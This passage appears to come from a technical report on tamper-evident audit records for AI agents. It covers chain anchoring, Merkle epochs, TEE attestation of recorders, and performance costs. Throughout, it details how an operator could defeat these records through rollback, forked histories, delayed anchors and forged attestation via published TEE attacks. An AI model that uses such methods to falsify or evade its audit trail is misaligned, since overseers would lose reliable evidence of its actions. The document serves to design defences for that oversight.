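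Bindschaedler and colleagues claim that a public chain is the only anchor in their comparison that doesn't require disputing parties to agree in advance on what to trust, as they must with a timestamp service or a transparency log.

Their own verification procedure undermines this claim. Each recorder has to publish its contract address and account outside the chain, for example in a signed manifest. Otherwise, the hospital could anchor different histories from two accounts, then give the regulator one account's address and the patient's lawyer the other's. Each history would match its own anchors. Within one account, the procedure treats the earlier of two roots for the same epoch as genuine and the later one as evidence of misbehavior, but this works only if everyone already knows which account to check.

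The other anchors need less prior agreement than claimed. A patient's lawyer who had never heard of the hospital's timestamp service could still accept its tokens afterwards if the service was independent and had a good record. Someone could equally reject a little-known layer-2 chain. With every type of anchor, the operator has to commit in advance to where it will anchor its roots, but the other party can decide later whether to trust that place.

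The chain's advantage is that the parties don't have to trust one named organization, and the roots survive if the hospital closes. This could matter to two companies that each distrust the other's choice of service. But Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test any of the alternatives, so their comparison rests on argument alone. They accept that a transparency log or timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler for parties that already have an agreed auditor. They also acknowledge that a root can't replace the payloads, so the parties need a separate arrangement for access to them.

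### What the tamper test measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues staged attacks on the Agent Flight Recorder, adding one layer of protection at a time and recording how often the verifier detected the attacks.

| Attack | Hash chain | With Merkle epochs added | With anchors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

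The Merkle layer detected the changes to the final event that the hash chain alone had missed, because the recorder had saved the hash of every event in each completed epoch and the altered event no longer matched its saved hash.

But the simulated attacker didn't change these saved hashes or the chain's later links. A real attacker could probably edit the hashes too, rebuild the tree and recompute every later root, and the altered log would pass all the verifier's checks. The Merkle layer therefore shortens proofs but doesn't protect a log from its owner. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could alter PunkGo's log this way. Against such an attacker, every figure in the first two columns would be 0%.

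With anchors, an attacker who recomputes the hashes is still detected, because the recomputed roots don't match the ones on the chain. This protects only events that an anchor already covers. The test log contained exactly 100 epochs of 100 events, so even its final event belonged to a completed epoch. If the log had stopped at 10,050 events, an attacker could have rewritten the last 50 and recomputed their hashes without detection.

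The fork test also favored the verifier. The researchers anchored the original history, created a second one with a separate recorder, and checked it against the original's anchors. No forked epoch matched. A dishonest hospital would anchor both histories from different accounts, and the verifier would then detect the fork only if it knew which account was authoritative.

### Choosing the epoch length

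The exposure window depends on the epoch length and on how long an anchor takes to become final. If the hospital anchors every 10 seconds and each anchor takes 5 seconds, a record is exposed for 5 to 15 seconds. Shorter epochs reduce this time but require more anchors.

An anchor costs the same however many records it covers. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test version of Base, a layer-2 chain, and measured an average of about 91,800 gas per anchor. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum and similar chains charge for work. They assumed an ether price of $2,500 and fees per unit of gas of 30 billionths of an ether on Ethereum and 0.01 billionths on a layer-2 chain. At these prices, an anchor costs $6.89 on Ethereum and about $0.0023 on the layer-2 chain. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 takes 1,000 anchors, which cost $6,885 on Ethereum or $2.30 on the layer-2 chain.

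The layer-2 chain comes out 3,000 times cheaper because the researchers assumed fees 3,000 times lower. Fees vary a great deal, and the calculation leaves out the separate charge that many layer-2 chains make for posting data to Ethereum. An operator should redo it with current prices. At the assumed fees, the hospital's options are:

| Epoch length | Records per epoch | Longest inclusion proof | Anchors per day | Daily cost on Ethereum | Daily cost on layer 2 |
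|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 | 10 hashes, 320 bytes | 86,400 | $594,864 | $198 |
| 10 seconds | 10,000 | 14 hashes, 448 bytes | 8,640 | $59,486 | $20 |
| 1 minute | 60,000 | 16 hashes, 512 bytes | 1,440 | $9,914 | $3.30 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 million | 22 hashes, 704 bytes | 24 | $165 | $0.06 |

Anchoring every ten seconds on a layer-2 chain looks sensible for the hospital. Even if fees were ten times higher than assumed, it would pay about $200 a day. The same schedule on Ethereum would cost nearly $22 million a year, so a hospital that insists on Ethereum could anchor there once an hour and send the 10-second roots to a timestamp service or the regulator. These figures exclude the cost of producing and storing the records.

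Short epochs help most when the operator learns only later which records are embarrassing. If a patient reacts badly to a dose an hour after the doctor approved it, a hospital with 10-second epochs can no longer rewrite the approval unnoticed, while one with hourly epochs might still have time. However, software that automatically falsifies records before the epoch ends can defeat even one-second epochs.

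### Late anchors and urgent events

An operator can lengthen the exposure window by delaying the next anchor. Suppose the hospital normally anchors every 10 seconds but sends nothing for 40 minutes after a patient collapses. When the next root arrives, the chain of roots will be unbroken and every inclusion proof will be valid. The auditor knows only that the records existed by the end of the 40 minutes, and the hospital could have rewritten any of them during that time.

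The delay may have an innocent cause, since the Agent Flight Recorder lets agents continue when a chain is unavailable and anchors their records later. The auditor can check whether other customers' anchors also stopped and whether the log contains failed attempts to send roots. If only the hospital's anchors stopped, the auditor should treat the records from that period as unprotected and look for copies elsewhere, such as at the model provider or the pharmacy. The auditor should also look at the pattern of gaps over months, because a hospital could create frequent short gaps so that a useful one doesn't stand out.

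Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that someone outside the operator monitor how regularly anchors arrive. A regulator or insurer could run a small program that raises an alert after, say, a minute without a new root. For these alerts to be meaningful, the hospital must publish its anchoring schedule in advance. Certificate log operators already make a similar commitment to a maximum delay for adding the entries they have accepted. The hospital should also anchor epochs with no events, so that a quiet night doesn't look like a missed anchor. When it retires a service, it should anchor a final root with the number of records.

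Kao suggests separate anchors for high-stakes decisions, such as assigning a patient to a group in a clinical trial or giving a controlled drug, and estimates that batching routine events cuts anchoring costs by a factor of 10 to 100. Brömme would also immediately anchor approvals, permission changes and policy exceptions. If the hospital approves 500 controlled drugs a day, anchoring each approval separately would cost $3,443 a day on Ethereum or $1.15 a day on a layer-2 chain at the assumed fees.

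The hospital can get the same protection by ending the epoch as soon as such an approval arrives. This costs no more than a separate anchor and also protects every other record waiting in the batch. For the most serious decisions, the service can wait for the anchor to be confirmed before it releases the drug, so the record is beyond the hospital's control before anyone knows the outcome. A delay of a few seconds would be acceptable for most prescriptions, though not in an emergency.

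Irregular anchors can reveal private information on a public chain. Anyone who knows the hospital's policy can infer from an extra root at 14:05:09 that a doctor has just approved a controlled drug. Anchoring at fixed one-second intervals would hide this for about $198 a day and still protect each approval almost immediately.

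## Binding the records to trusted hardware

Hash chains and anchors make later changes to the recorder's entries detectable, but they don't show which software wrote those entries. If a hospital patches its recorder to skip certain tool calls, the chain stays unbroken and the anchors still match. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide evidence about the recorder's code, but only if the recorder creates its signing key inside the TEE and the hardware attests to that key. This evidence is much weaker when the operator owns the machine, because researchers have found several ways for owners to forge it.

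### Why a measurement in a field proves nothing

Kao's layout has a field for the TEE's measurement, the processor's hash of the code it loaded. Kao treats TEEs as optional and does not cover key management, so the construction works the same whether the signing key is inside the TEE or on an ordinary server.

This makes the field easy to fake. The auditor needs to know the published recorder's measurement to compare it, so the hospital knows it too. The hospital can run a patched recorder on an ordinary server, write the published measurement into every record, and sign the records with its own key. Every hash and signature will be valid. Kao's theorems still hold, because the false measurement was part of the event from the start.

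Storing a complete, hardware-signed attestation report in the records doesn't prove that the published recorder produced them. The hospital could run that recorder in a real TEE for a minute, save the report, and copy it into records that the patched recorder signs. The report would show only that a TEE once ran the published code. A hardware security module doesn't help either, since it would sign the patched recorder's records too.

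### Binding the key to the code

The hardware has to attest to the code and the key together:

1. The recorder starts inside the TEE, and the processor measures its code.
2. The recorder generates a key pair there, and the private key never leaves the TEE.
3. Someone outside the hospital sends a fresh random challenge.
4. The recorder passes the public key and the challenge to the hardware, which signs them along with the measurement.
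5. The verifier checks the hardware's signature, the challenge and the firmware version, and compares the measurement with that of the published build.
6. The recorder signs every record with the private key, and the auditor accepts only signatures that match the attested public key.

A patched recorder can't get the published recorder's private key. It can generate its own, but the hardware will then attest to that key alongside the patched code's measurement, and step 5 will fail.

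The comparison in step 5 is useful only if someone independent has read the source code, compiled it and got the same measurement. Otherwise, the auditor compares the measurement with a number that the hospital chose.

The challenge prevents the hospital from reusing an old report, but an auditor who arrives months later can't tell whether the challenge was fresh. The hospital can solve this by using an unpredictable public value as the challenge, such as the latest root of a witnessed transparency log, and anchoring the report immediately. The report must then have been made between the root's publication and the anchoring.

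Attestation identifies the software a machine runs but doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. Signed records should be less vulnerable, since the compromised machine can't sign them without the attested key. But it could still receive patient data that the hospital meant for the attested machine.

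### The Attested Inference Receipt

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF in July 2026, applies this approach by defining one signed receipt per inference, meaning one run of a model on one request. It supports two kinds of TEE: AWS's Nitro Enclaves, and Intel's TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine.

The software that runs the model generates the signing key inside the TEE. On Nitro, it puts the 32-byte public key in a field of the attestation document, which AWS's hardware signs. TDX provides 64 bytes for such data. The draft fills them with a hash computed over the signing key, a challenge and several other values, each preceded by its length where needed.

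A receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones, in deterministic CBOR. Every field has the same signature, but an auditor can confirm some of them much better than others:

| Contents of the receipt | How an auditor can confirm them |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and the response | Hash the stored payloads |
| Hash of the model's files | Compare it with the hash of a known copy |
| Hash of the attestation document | Obtain the document, verify it and hash it |
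| TEE measurements | Compare them with the verified document |
| Challenge (optional) | Only the party that chose it can confirm it |
| Time, sequence number, model name, policy version, running time, memory use | No independent check; the software reports them itself |

The software copies the measurements into the receipt and signs them with its own key, so they are no better evidence than the measurement in Kao's field until the auditor compares them with the attestation document. In TDX, the required measurements cover the platform, while those that identify the application are optional. A receipt without the optional ones could match the attestation document and still not show which program ran, so Tsyrulnikov requires the verifier to insist on them. The verifier must also reject TEEs in debug mode, which lets the host inspect the protected memory.

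An auditor can skip the attestation and check only the signature and format, but the draft forbids calling the result proof that a TEE was involved. Tsyrulnikov's own software performs the full check only on Nitro. On TDX, it splits the evidence between two attestation documents. The draft doesn't allow such a split for this purpose, so those receipts count only as ordinary signed records.

A fully verified receipt doesn't prove when the inference ran or that the model produced the response from the request. The software usually obtains its attestation when it starts, so a receipt from Friday may rely on an attestation document from Monday. Verification then shows that a key bound to the code attested on Monday signed the receipt. On Nitro, the time comes from the host's clock, which the operator may control. The two payload hashes identify a request and a response, but the auditor has to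 infer from the attested code that the model produced one from the other.

The model hash identifies the model's files but not the exact computation. Software can convert a model to lower-precision numbers while loading it, which may change the replies but not the hash. The receipt also has no field for settings such as temperature. Tsyrulnikov suggests adding them in a later version but notes that an auditor generally couldn't confirm them by rerunning the model, because inference on GPUs and similar chips doesn't give bit-for-bit identical results.

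The draft leaves out chains of steps and the use of transparency logs. At the hospital, each request produces four events, and only the model call would get a receipt. The patient data, the interaction check and the doctor's approval would still need the hospital's own evidence records. The hospital can hash the receipt into the environment field of the model call's record, so that the chain and the anchors also protect the receipt. With 21.6 million model calls a day and receipts typically under 1 KB, storing the receipts would add at most about 22 GB a day.

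Tsyrulnikov allows the receipt key to sign only receipts, so that nobody can pass off a signature made for another purpose as a receipt. The recorder therefore needs a separate attested key to sign its own records. The rule also prevents an old receipt key from signing a handover to a new one, so each new key needs its own attestation. Rotating keys every minute would require 1,440 attestations a day for each machine.

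An operator should also ask about licensing before building on the draft. Tsyrulnikov has filed a patent disclosure with the IETF that gives only an email address for licensing inquiries.

### Covering the GPU

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which the CPU's attestation doesn't cover. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential-computing mode and provides its own attestation. Tsyrulnikov tested the receipts on a Google Cloud server with an H100, but those receipts contained evidence only from the Intel CPU. The draft forbids presenting such a receipt as evidence about the GPU.

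If the GPU is unprotected, someone who controls the machine may be able to change the model in GPU memory after the CPU has hashed the approved files. The receipt would then pair the approved model's hash with an altered model's reply. To rule this out, the auditor needs a report from every GPU that runs the model, showing that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode. The auditor also needs evidence that each GPU is attached to the attested virtual machine.

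Proving that the GPU belongs to the machine is harder than proving that it is genuine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke the CPU's attestation, then presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own. Their workload passed Nvidia's check while running without any TEE protection.

As one defense, the attested code on the CPU can send each GPU a fresh challenge, refuse to load the model if the check fails, and hash the GPU's report into the record. The auditor then relies on the CPU's attestation for both processors. Standards for combining CPU and GPU attestation are still in development. A hospital that rents its model can't do any of this itself and has to ask the provider for the evidence.

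Confidential inference also slows the model down. Tsyrulnikov mentions measuring the overhead on Nitro and TDX, but the draft gives no figures. The hospital should run a sample of its own requests at normal load, with the protection on and off, and compare the time per reply and the number of replies per second. The sample should include long prompts, because encrypting the data that moves between the CPU and the GPU adds to the overhead. Attestation should add little, since it happens once per session rather than once per record.

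The hospital could also put only the recorder in a TEE and run the model outside it. The model would then run at full speed, and the auditor would still have evidence about the logging code, but not about which model answered.

### Restarting from an old state

A TEE loses the contents of its memory when it restarts. To continue the same chain, the recorder has to save its latest link, sequence number and private key to disk, encrypted so that only the same code can read them. The hospital can't read or edit the file, but it can keep old copies.

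Suppose the recorder saves its state at 2:00 p.m. and logs a doctor's approval of a wrong dose at 2:05. The hospital then stops the machine, restores the 2:00 file and restarts the recorder, which logs different events for those five minutes. Attestation doesn't reveal this attack, called a rollback, because the code and the key are both genuine.

A monotonic counter, which can only go up, can prevent the hospital from rolling the recorder back to an earlier saved state. The recorder increases the counter whenever it saves its state, and stores the new value in the file. After a restart, it rejects any file with a lower value than the counter. The counter has to be somewhere the hospital can't reset it, such as a security chip or an outside service. If the recorder increases it only every ten seconds, the hospital can still roll back up to ten seconds. If the recorder crashes after increasing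 the counter but before saving the file, it will reject its own latest file, so it needs a recovery procedure that a dishonest operator can't exploit.

The sequence number in Tsyrulnikov's receipts can't serve as this counter because it resets after every restart. The draft tells verifiers not to treat it as evidence that a receipt is fresh.

Outside anchors let other people detect a rollback of any epoch the hospital has already anchored. The recorder can also request the latest anchor when it restarts, and stop if its saved state is older. The hospital controls the network and could replay an old response, so the anchoring service should sign its response together with a fresh challenge from the recorder.

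A counter can reveal a rollback that anchors miss within the exposure window. For a hospital that anchors every ten seconds, the counter protects only the last few seconds of records. It is more useful to an operator that anchors once an hour. In either case, the auditor can inspect the anchors directly but has to trust that the attested code checked the counter.

The recorder can avoid saving its private key by generating a new key pair at each restart and registering the public key with an outside party. Registration also helps against cloning, in which the hospital runs two copies of the genuine recorder, feeds them different events, and later shows whichever log it prefers. Both copies pass attestation, so the outside party should accept only one active key at a time and require each new registration to include the last anchored tip.

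### What an attested gateway can show

An operator can switch off an ordinary logging gateway and later claim it was on. With an attested gateway, the auditor can read the published code and confirm that it saves a record before forwarding each call and has no setting that disables logging. If the gateway's measurement matches that code, the auditor can use the code to check whether the operator could have disabled logging.

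This is a real improvement, but it applies only to calls that reach the gateway. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for isolating virtual machines, also points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. The hospital needs further measures to close the remaining gaps:

| Remaining gap | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent calls a tool by another route | Make the tools accept calls only from the attested gateway |
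| The hospital changes a settings file | Include the settings in the measurement or hash them into the records |
| The hospital deletes signed records from its disk | Send each record or its hash to an outside party before forwarding the call |
| The code contains a bug that skips some calls | Have independent reviewers test the code, and compare its log with a second writer's |
| The agent or a tool sends false information | Obtain a separate record from the tool, the doctor or the model provider |

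The first remedy, making the prescription system accept only requests that the gateway has signed with its attested key, is the most important because stopping the gateway then also stops the prescriptions. This works only if the hospital cannot create other accounts, but the hospital often administers the prescription system itself. An outside pharmacy that requires the gateway's signature would provide much stronger evidence.

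An attested gateway should also fail closed, blocking any call whose record it cannot save. The hospital controls the gateway's disk and network, so it can make saving fail at any time. If the gateway then let calls through, the hospital could turn off logging by unplugging the disk, and the gateway's measurement would still be correct.

### Attacks on server TEEs

All of this evidence depends on the processor protecting its secrets. Chuang and colleagues broke this protection with physical access to a server, as did De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) in *DDRop*. The attacks in *Mior* (2026) and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) need only software, as does Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. SGX, which appears in the table, is an older Intel technology that isolates single programs.

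| Attack | What the attacker needs | Affected systems | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment | 5th-generation Intel Xeon (SGX and TDX), AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) | Stole Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | Control of the server's software, brief physical access and $159 of parts | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR5 memory | On TDX, a virtual machine with a backdoor passed attestation as a trusted one |
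| Fabricked | Control of the host's software | AMD Zen 5 EPYC | Forged attestation reports |
| Mior | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Forged attestation reports |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | Software alone | AMD EPYC Milan | Extracted the root seed of the attestation key |

Stealing an Intel attestation key is especially damaging because the thief can sign attestation reports on any computer, without a TEE. The hospital could create a signing key on an ordinary server and produce a report saying that the published recorder had created it inside a TEE. Every step of the binding procedure would appear to succeed. Chuang and colleagues took their keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so checking the firmware version wouldn't have revealed the problem.

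The cost is also far lower than people had assumed. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment and built theirs from secondhand parts. The DDRop figure excludes research and assembly labor, but the researchers have published the designs. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read data from it.

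DDRop exploits the same kind of weakness as a rollback, on a smaller scale. The processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted, but not that the memory holds the latest data. A recorder could therefore read an old value as if it were current, even without a restart.

Another attack, *SKYFALL*, lets privileged software on AMD processors read data from protected virtual machines. A recorder's private key held in such a machine might therefore be at risk, although the attack doesn't forge attestation directly.

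Manufacturers mostly don't promise to prevent physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix requires new hardware.

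AMD did release updates for a physical attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that attack out of scope too. It also released firmware updates for Fabricked, which needs no physical access. An auditor should therefore still reject outdated firmware, but an update doesn't make a stolen key trustworthy again. Tsyrulnikov's draft has no way to revoke a compromised machine, so the auditor has to follow the manufacturers' security notices.

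### When the operator owns the machine

Chuang and colleagues point out that manufacturers design server TEEs on the assumption that the operator will keep the machine physically secure, but many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. AI logs kept as evidence against the operator are one such application.

A hospital that runs the recorder on its own server has all the access these attacks require. A few hundred dollars of equipment and a skilled technician are a small obstacle in a lawsuit worth millions. Attestation still helps against a remote intruder who has only a user account, and it catches accidental changes to the recorder. But a patient's lawyer shouldn't accept attestation alone as evidence that the hospital ran the published code.

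If the hospital instead rents the machine from a cloud company, it has neither physical access nor control of the host's software, so it would need help from someone at the cloud company to carry out the attacks in the table. The evidence is therefore strongest when the operator and the machine's owner are independent, and it loses this advantage if the cloud company is a party to the dispute.

The auditor then has to confirm that the recorder ran in the cloud company's data center, which ordinary attestation doesn't show. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show this, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations endorse particular TEEs. Chuang and colleagues also describe a list of individual processors known to be in secure locations. All three approaches replace some trust in the hardware with trust in whoever vouches for its location.

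The hospital can limit the damage from future attacks by anchoring each attestation report and public key when the recorder starts. If someone extracts the machine's attestation key in 2028, they can forge a report that appears to date from 2026, but they can't give it a 2026 anchor. So a report anchored in 2026 remains useful unless the attacker already had the key then. A forged attestation also doesn't let anyone change a record that an anchor covers.

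## Measuring and reducing the cost at high event rates

At the hospital's 1,000 events a second, hashing and signing the records uses about 3% of one processor core. Saving the records to disk takes much longer, and a recorder that pauses to seal each epoch can delay hundreds of events. An operator that plans capacity from the speed of the cryptography alone will therefore overestimate how many events its recorder can handle.

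### Checking Kao's figures

Kao wrote a prototype in Rust, a language that compiles to fast machine code, and ran it on a server with 16 cores. The events were synthetic, with randomly generated metadata. Kao's companion paper gives the full results:

| Task | Records per second | Stated time per record |
|---|---|---|
| Generate on one thread | 35,000 | 28.4 µs |
| Generate on 16 cores | 280,000 | 5.7 µs |
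| Verify on 16 cores | 250,000 | 6.1 µs |
| Verify on a GPU | 400,000 | 2.5 µs |

Each record takes 28.4 microseconds (µs, or millionths of a second), so processing 1,000 records per second takes 2.8% of one core's time, which is 28.4 milliseconds (ms) of every second.

Throughput rose from 35,000 records per second on one thread to 280,000 on 16 cores. Kao calls this "near-linear", but it is an eightfold increase, half of what linear scaling would give. Each record used 57 µs of core time (16 ÷ 280,000), twice as much as on one thread. The stated 5.7 µs matches neither this nor the 3.6 µs between finished records, and may be a misplaced decimal point. The 6.1 µs stated for verification has the same problem, since the throughput implies either 64 µs of core time or 4 µs between records.

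The throughput figures are therefore safer to use. Only the one-thread figure applies to a single hash chain that covers the signatures, but it still gives the hospital 35 times the capacity it needs.

At these rates, an auditor could verify a day's 86.4 million records in about six minutes on the server, or under four on the GPU. The GPU is only 1.6 times faster, even though fixed-size records suit GPUs. Checking large payloads would add to these times. If a processor hashes a gigabyte per second, hashing a 50-megabyte scan takes 50 ms, about the time it takes to generate 1,760 of Kao's synthetic records.

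Kao's storage estimate is also hard to explain. A million 320-byte records take up 320 MB, but Kao puts the total at "a few gigabytes", including signatures and "minimal metadata". Three gigabytes would be 3,000 bytes per record, of which only 320 are evidence. Database indexes and readable copies of the fields could account for some of the rest. The difference matters to a buyer because the hospital's log would grow by 259 GB a day instead of 27.6 GB. The simplest way to find the true size is to load a million records into the actual database and measure it.

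Even so, payloads will usually take up far more space than evidence. If the hospital's payloads average 20 KB, they total 1.7 TB a day, and the 320-byte evidence records add 1.6% to that.

### Where the slowest events come from

Bindschaedler and colleagues timed the Agent Flight Recorder, a Python prototype, while adding one layer at a time. Their main test used 10,000 synthetic events in epochs of 100. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of events finish.

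| Configuration | Median | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 |
| Structured events in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 10 µs | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle epochs | 48.8 µs | 4,068 µs | 512 |
| With anchors | 47.6 µs | 30,021 µs | 512 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system uses about 48 µs and 512 bytes per event, which is 27 µs and 240 bytes more than plain JSON logging. Their paper describes the totals as the amounts added. The hash chain adds 42 µs to the CBOR version, and much of that is probably Python overhead. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating-system kernel that checks agents' tool calls, reports 0.73 µs per unsigned hash-chain entry.

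Sealing an epoch adds a delay that the medians don't show. Every hundredth event has to wait about 4 ms while the recorder builds the Merkle tree. With anchoring on, the recorder also prepares and signs a blockchain transaction, which takes another 26 ms. The signature can't account for much of this, since *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), which describes another system for controlling agents, reports about 0.1 ms for the same general type of signature, ECDSA. The rest of the time is probably spent in the Python software that assembles the transaction.

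The recorder can handle around 2,900 events a second. In every 100 events, the first 99 take 4.7 ms in total and the hundredth, which seals the epoch, takes 30 ms, so all 100 take nearly 35 ms. Calculating the limit from the median of 47.6 µs would give about 21,000 events a second, because the median doesn't reflect the sealing time. The hospital would be within the lower limit, though sealing ten epochs a second would take up 30% of the recorder's time.

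With longer epochs, each transaction covers more events, but each pause is longer. If the time to build the tree grows with the number of records, a 10-second epoch of 10,000 records would stop the recorder for about 0.4 seconds, while 400 events queued. The recorder can avoid this by building the tree as records arrive. Whenever it has two neighboring subtrees of equal size, it hashes them together, which averages about one extra hash per record. At the end of the epoch, it has only a few hashes left to combine. A separate thread can then sign and send the transaction, as Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend for production.

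In a replay of five SWE-agent runs, the full system added about 14 µs to a baseline of 2.4 µs, partly because real events had fewer filled-in fields. The replay had only 38 events, too few to say much about the slowest ones, and included no approvals or delegations.

### Saving a record takes longer than signing it

The cryptography also took microseconds in other measurements from 2026. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, measured 23 µs to create an Ed25519 signature and 67 µs to check one on an Apple computer. *AuditWeave* (2026), a Python recorder with a hash chain, takes 22.4 µs per event, or about 44,600 events a second on one core. That is 93 times as long as adding an event to a plain list in memory, which takes only 0.24 µs.

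Writing an audit entry to a database takes milliseconds, much longer than keeping it in memory. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), which proposes a way to audit agents that change over time, reports that writing a hash-chained entry took 39 to 56 µs in an in-memory test version and 6.34 ms in a real product that used a database. The database figure is more than a hundred times higher, though it comes from only 20 writes.

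PunkGo, the program that records agents' actions on a personal computer, is also limited by storage. Zhang measured 0.7 to 1.3 ms per action and about 400 actions a second, less than half the rate the hospital needs. PunkGo also slows down as the log grows, because it loads every stored hash each time it adds a record. Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000 entries, which the hospital reaches in 100 seconds. Loading every hash is a flaw in the implementation, since a Merkle tree doesn't require it.

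The slowest figure, about 4.3 calls a second, comes from a program described in *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) that checks each tool call by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Before it allows a call, the program saves the full action and an audit entry and forces both onto the disk. This and the policy check add about 85 ms, and starting the program afresh for every call adds about 140 ms more. Zhou didn't time the disk writes separately, so they may account for only part of the 85 ms. A gateway that runs continuously would avoid the startup time.

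A recorder can write records to disk in groups and still hold each action until its own record is saved. At 6.34 ms per write, a recorder that saved each record separately could manage only 158 a second. At the hospital, six or seven new records arrive during each write, and the recorder can save them all in the next one. If writing a small group takes about as long as writing a single record, no event waits for more than two writes, or about 13 ms.

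*Authenticated Workflows* writes its audit log in the background through a buffer, which is faster because the action doesn't have to wait for the write. However, a crash can destroy the record of an action that has already happened.

### Comparing the delay with a model call

Most of these delays are small next to the time a language model takes to reply. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents from different organizations, reports that all its checks for a request with one tool call take about 174 µs, or 0.02% of a one-second model call. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports on Aegis, a firewall that inspects tool calls and produces signed, chained records. Its median delay was 8.3 ms, and one call in a hundred took longer than 23.1 ms, compared with 1 to 30 seconds for a model call. Most of Aegis's work is inspection and network traffic rather than logging.

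At the hospital, each request produces four events. If the system waits 13 ms for each event's record, the request takes 52 ms longer. That is about 1% of a five-second model reply, too little for a doctor to notice.

But tool calls can be much quicker than model calls. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions as they run, added about 2.7 ms per execution, which lengthened a minimal action by 65.9% but a batch of 50 parallel actions by only 4.4%. If the hospital's interaction checker answers in 5 ms, waiting 13 ms for a record more than triples the time for that step. An agent that makes thousands of such calls in a row will slow down noticeably. The operator could let read-only calls proceed before their records reach the disk, so that only calls that change something have to wait.

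A small delay also doesn't show that a recorder can keep up. Zhou's 85 ms delay would hardly be noticeable beside a five-second reply, but each copy of the program handles only 4.3 calls a second, so the hospital would need more than 230 copies. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* limits its result to the overhead per request, because its tests didn't include heavy load or thousands of agents.

### Signing every record or every batch

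An operator can reduce the number of signatures by grouping records into batches and signing the root of a Merkle tree for each batch, instead of signing every record. Tree building is fast enough to make this practical. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 entries a second for a Merkle pipeline on synthetic device logs. At the hospital, a batch of 1,000 records takes one second to fill.

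| | One signature per record | One signature per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures per day | 86.4 million | 86,400 |
| Storage per day | 27.6 GB | 22.1 GB |
| Time to check a day's signatures on one core, at 67 µs each | 96 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Longest wait for a signature | Microseconds | About 1 second |
| Data needed to prove one record | 320 bytes | 640 bytes |

Without its signature, an eight-field record shrinks from 320 bytes to 256. The 86,400 batch signatures take up 5.5 MB a day, and the hospital can rebuild the trees from the records instead of storing them. To prove a single record, the hospital supplies the record, the batch signature and an inclusion proof of ten hashes. An auditor who checks the whole day has to rebuild every tree, which takes about two hashes per record, or a few minutes on one core.

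The disadvantage is that a record can go unsigned for up to a second. During that time, an intruder who gets into the recorder can change the record without the private key. The service may also act on an approval before its record is signed. If the recorder crashes, the last batch may have no signature.

The hospital gains little by accepting this, so it should sign every record. Batching would save a small fraction of one core and 5.5 GB a day (about 2 TB a year), which is little next to 1.7 TB of payloads a day. Batching makes more sense above roughly 30,000 events a second on one chain, where Kao's single thread runs out of capacity, or with quantum-resistant signatures, which are far larger.

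An operator can also close a batch early when it contains an approval or prescription, as with anchors. This is a better compromise than signing those events individually and batching the rest, which would show anyone with a copy of the log which events the operator considers important. Closing a batch early can still reveal when such events occur.

### What Nitro does at much higher rates

Nitro, the Linux logger with an encrypted running tag, handles a much heavier load. Zhao and colleagues compared it with QuickLog2, the fastest earlier tamper-evident logger they knew of, on a virtual machine with 36 logical cores. They measured how much processor time logging added to a program. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower under stress and 2 to 10 times lower in everyday programs such as a web browser.

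The difference in lost entries was even more striking. The table shows the range over seven stress tests. eAudit is a fast logger without tamper evidence. Zhao and colleagues added Nitro's cryptography to it to make eAudit-SEC.

| Logger | Tamper-evident? | Entries lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit-SEC | Yes | 10–52% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2.2% |

QuickLog2 relies on Auditd, the standard Linux audit program, which discards entries under load, so some of QuickLog2's losses come from Auditd rather than the cryptography. The results for eAudit are more informative, because eAudit lost almost no entries on its own but up to half of them with Nitro's cryptography added. Nitro avoids these losses in several ways.

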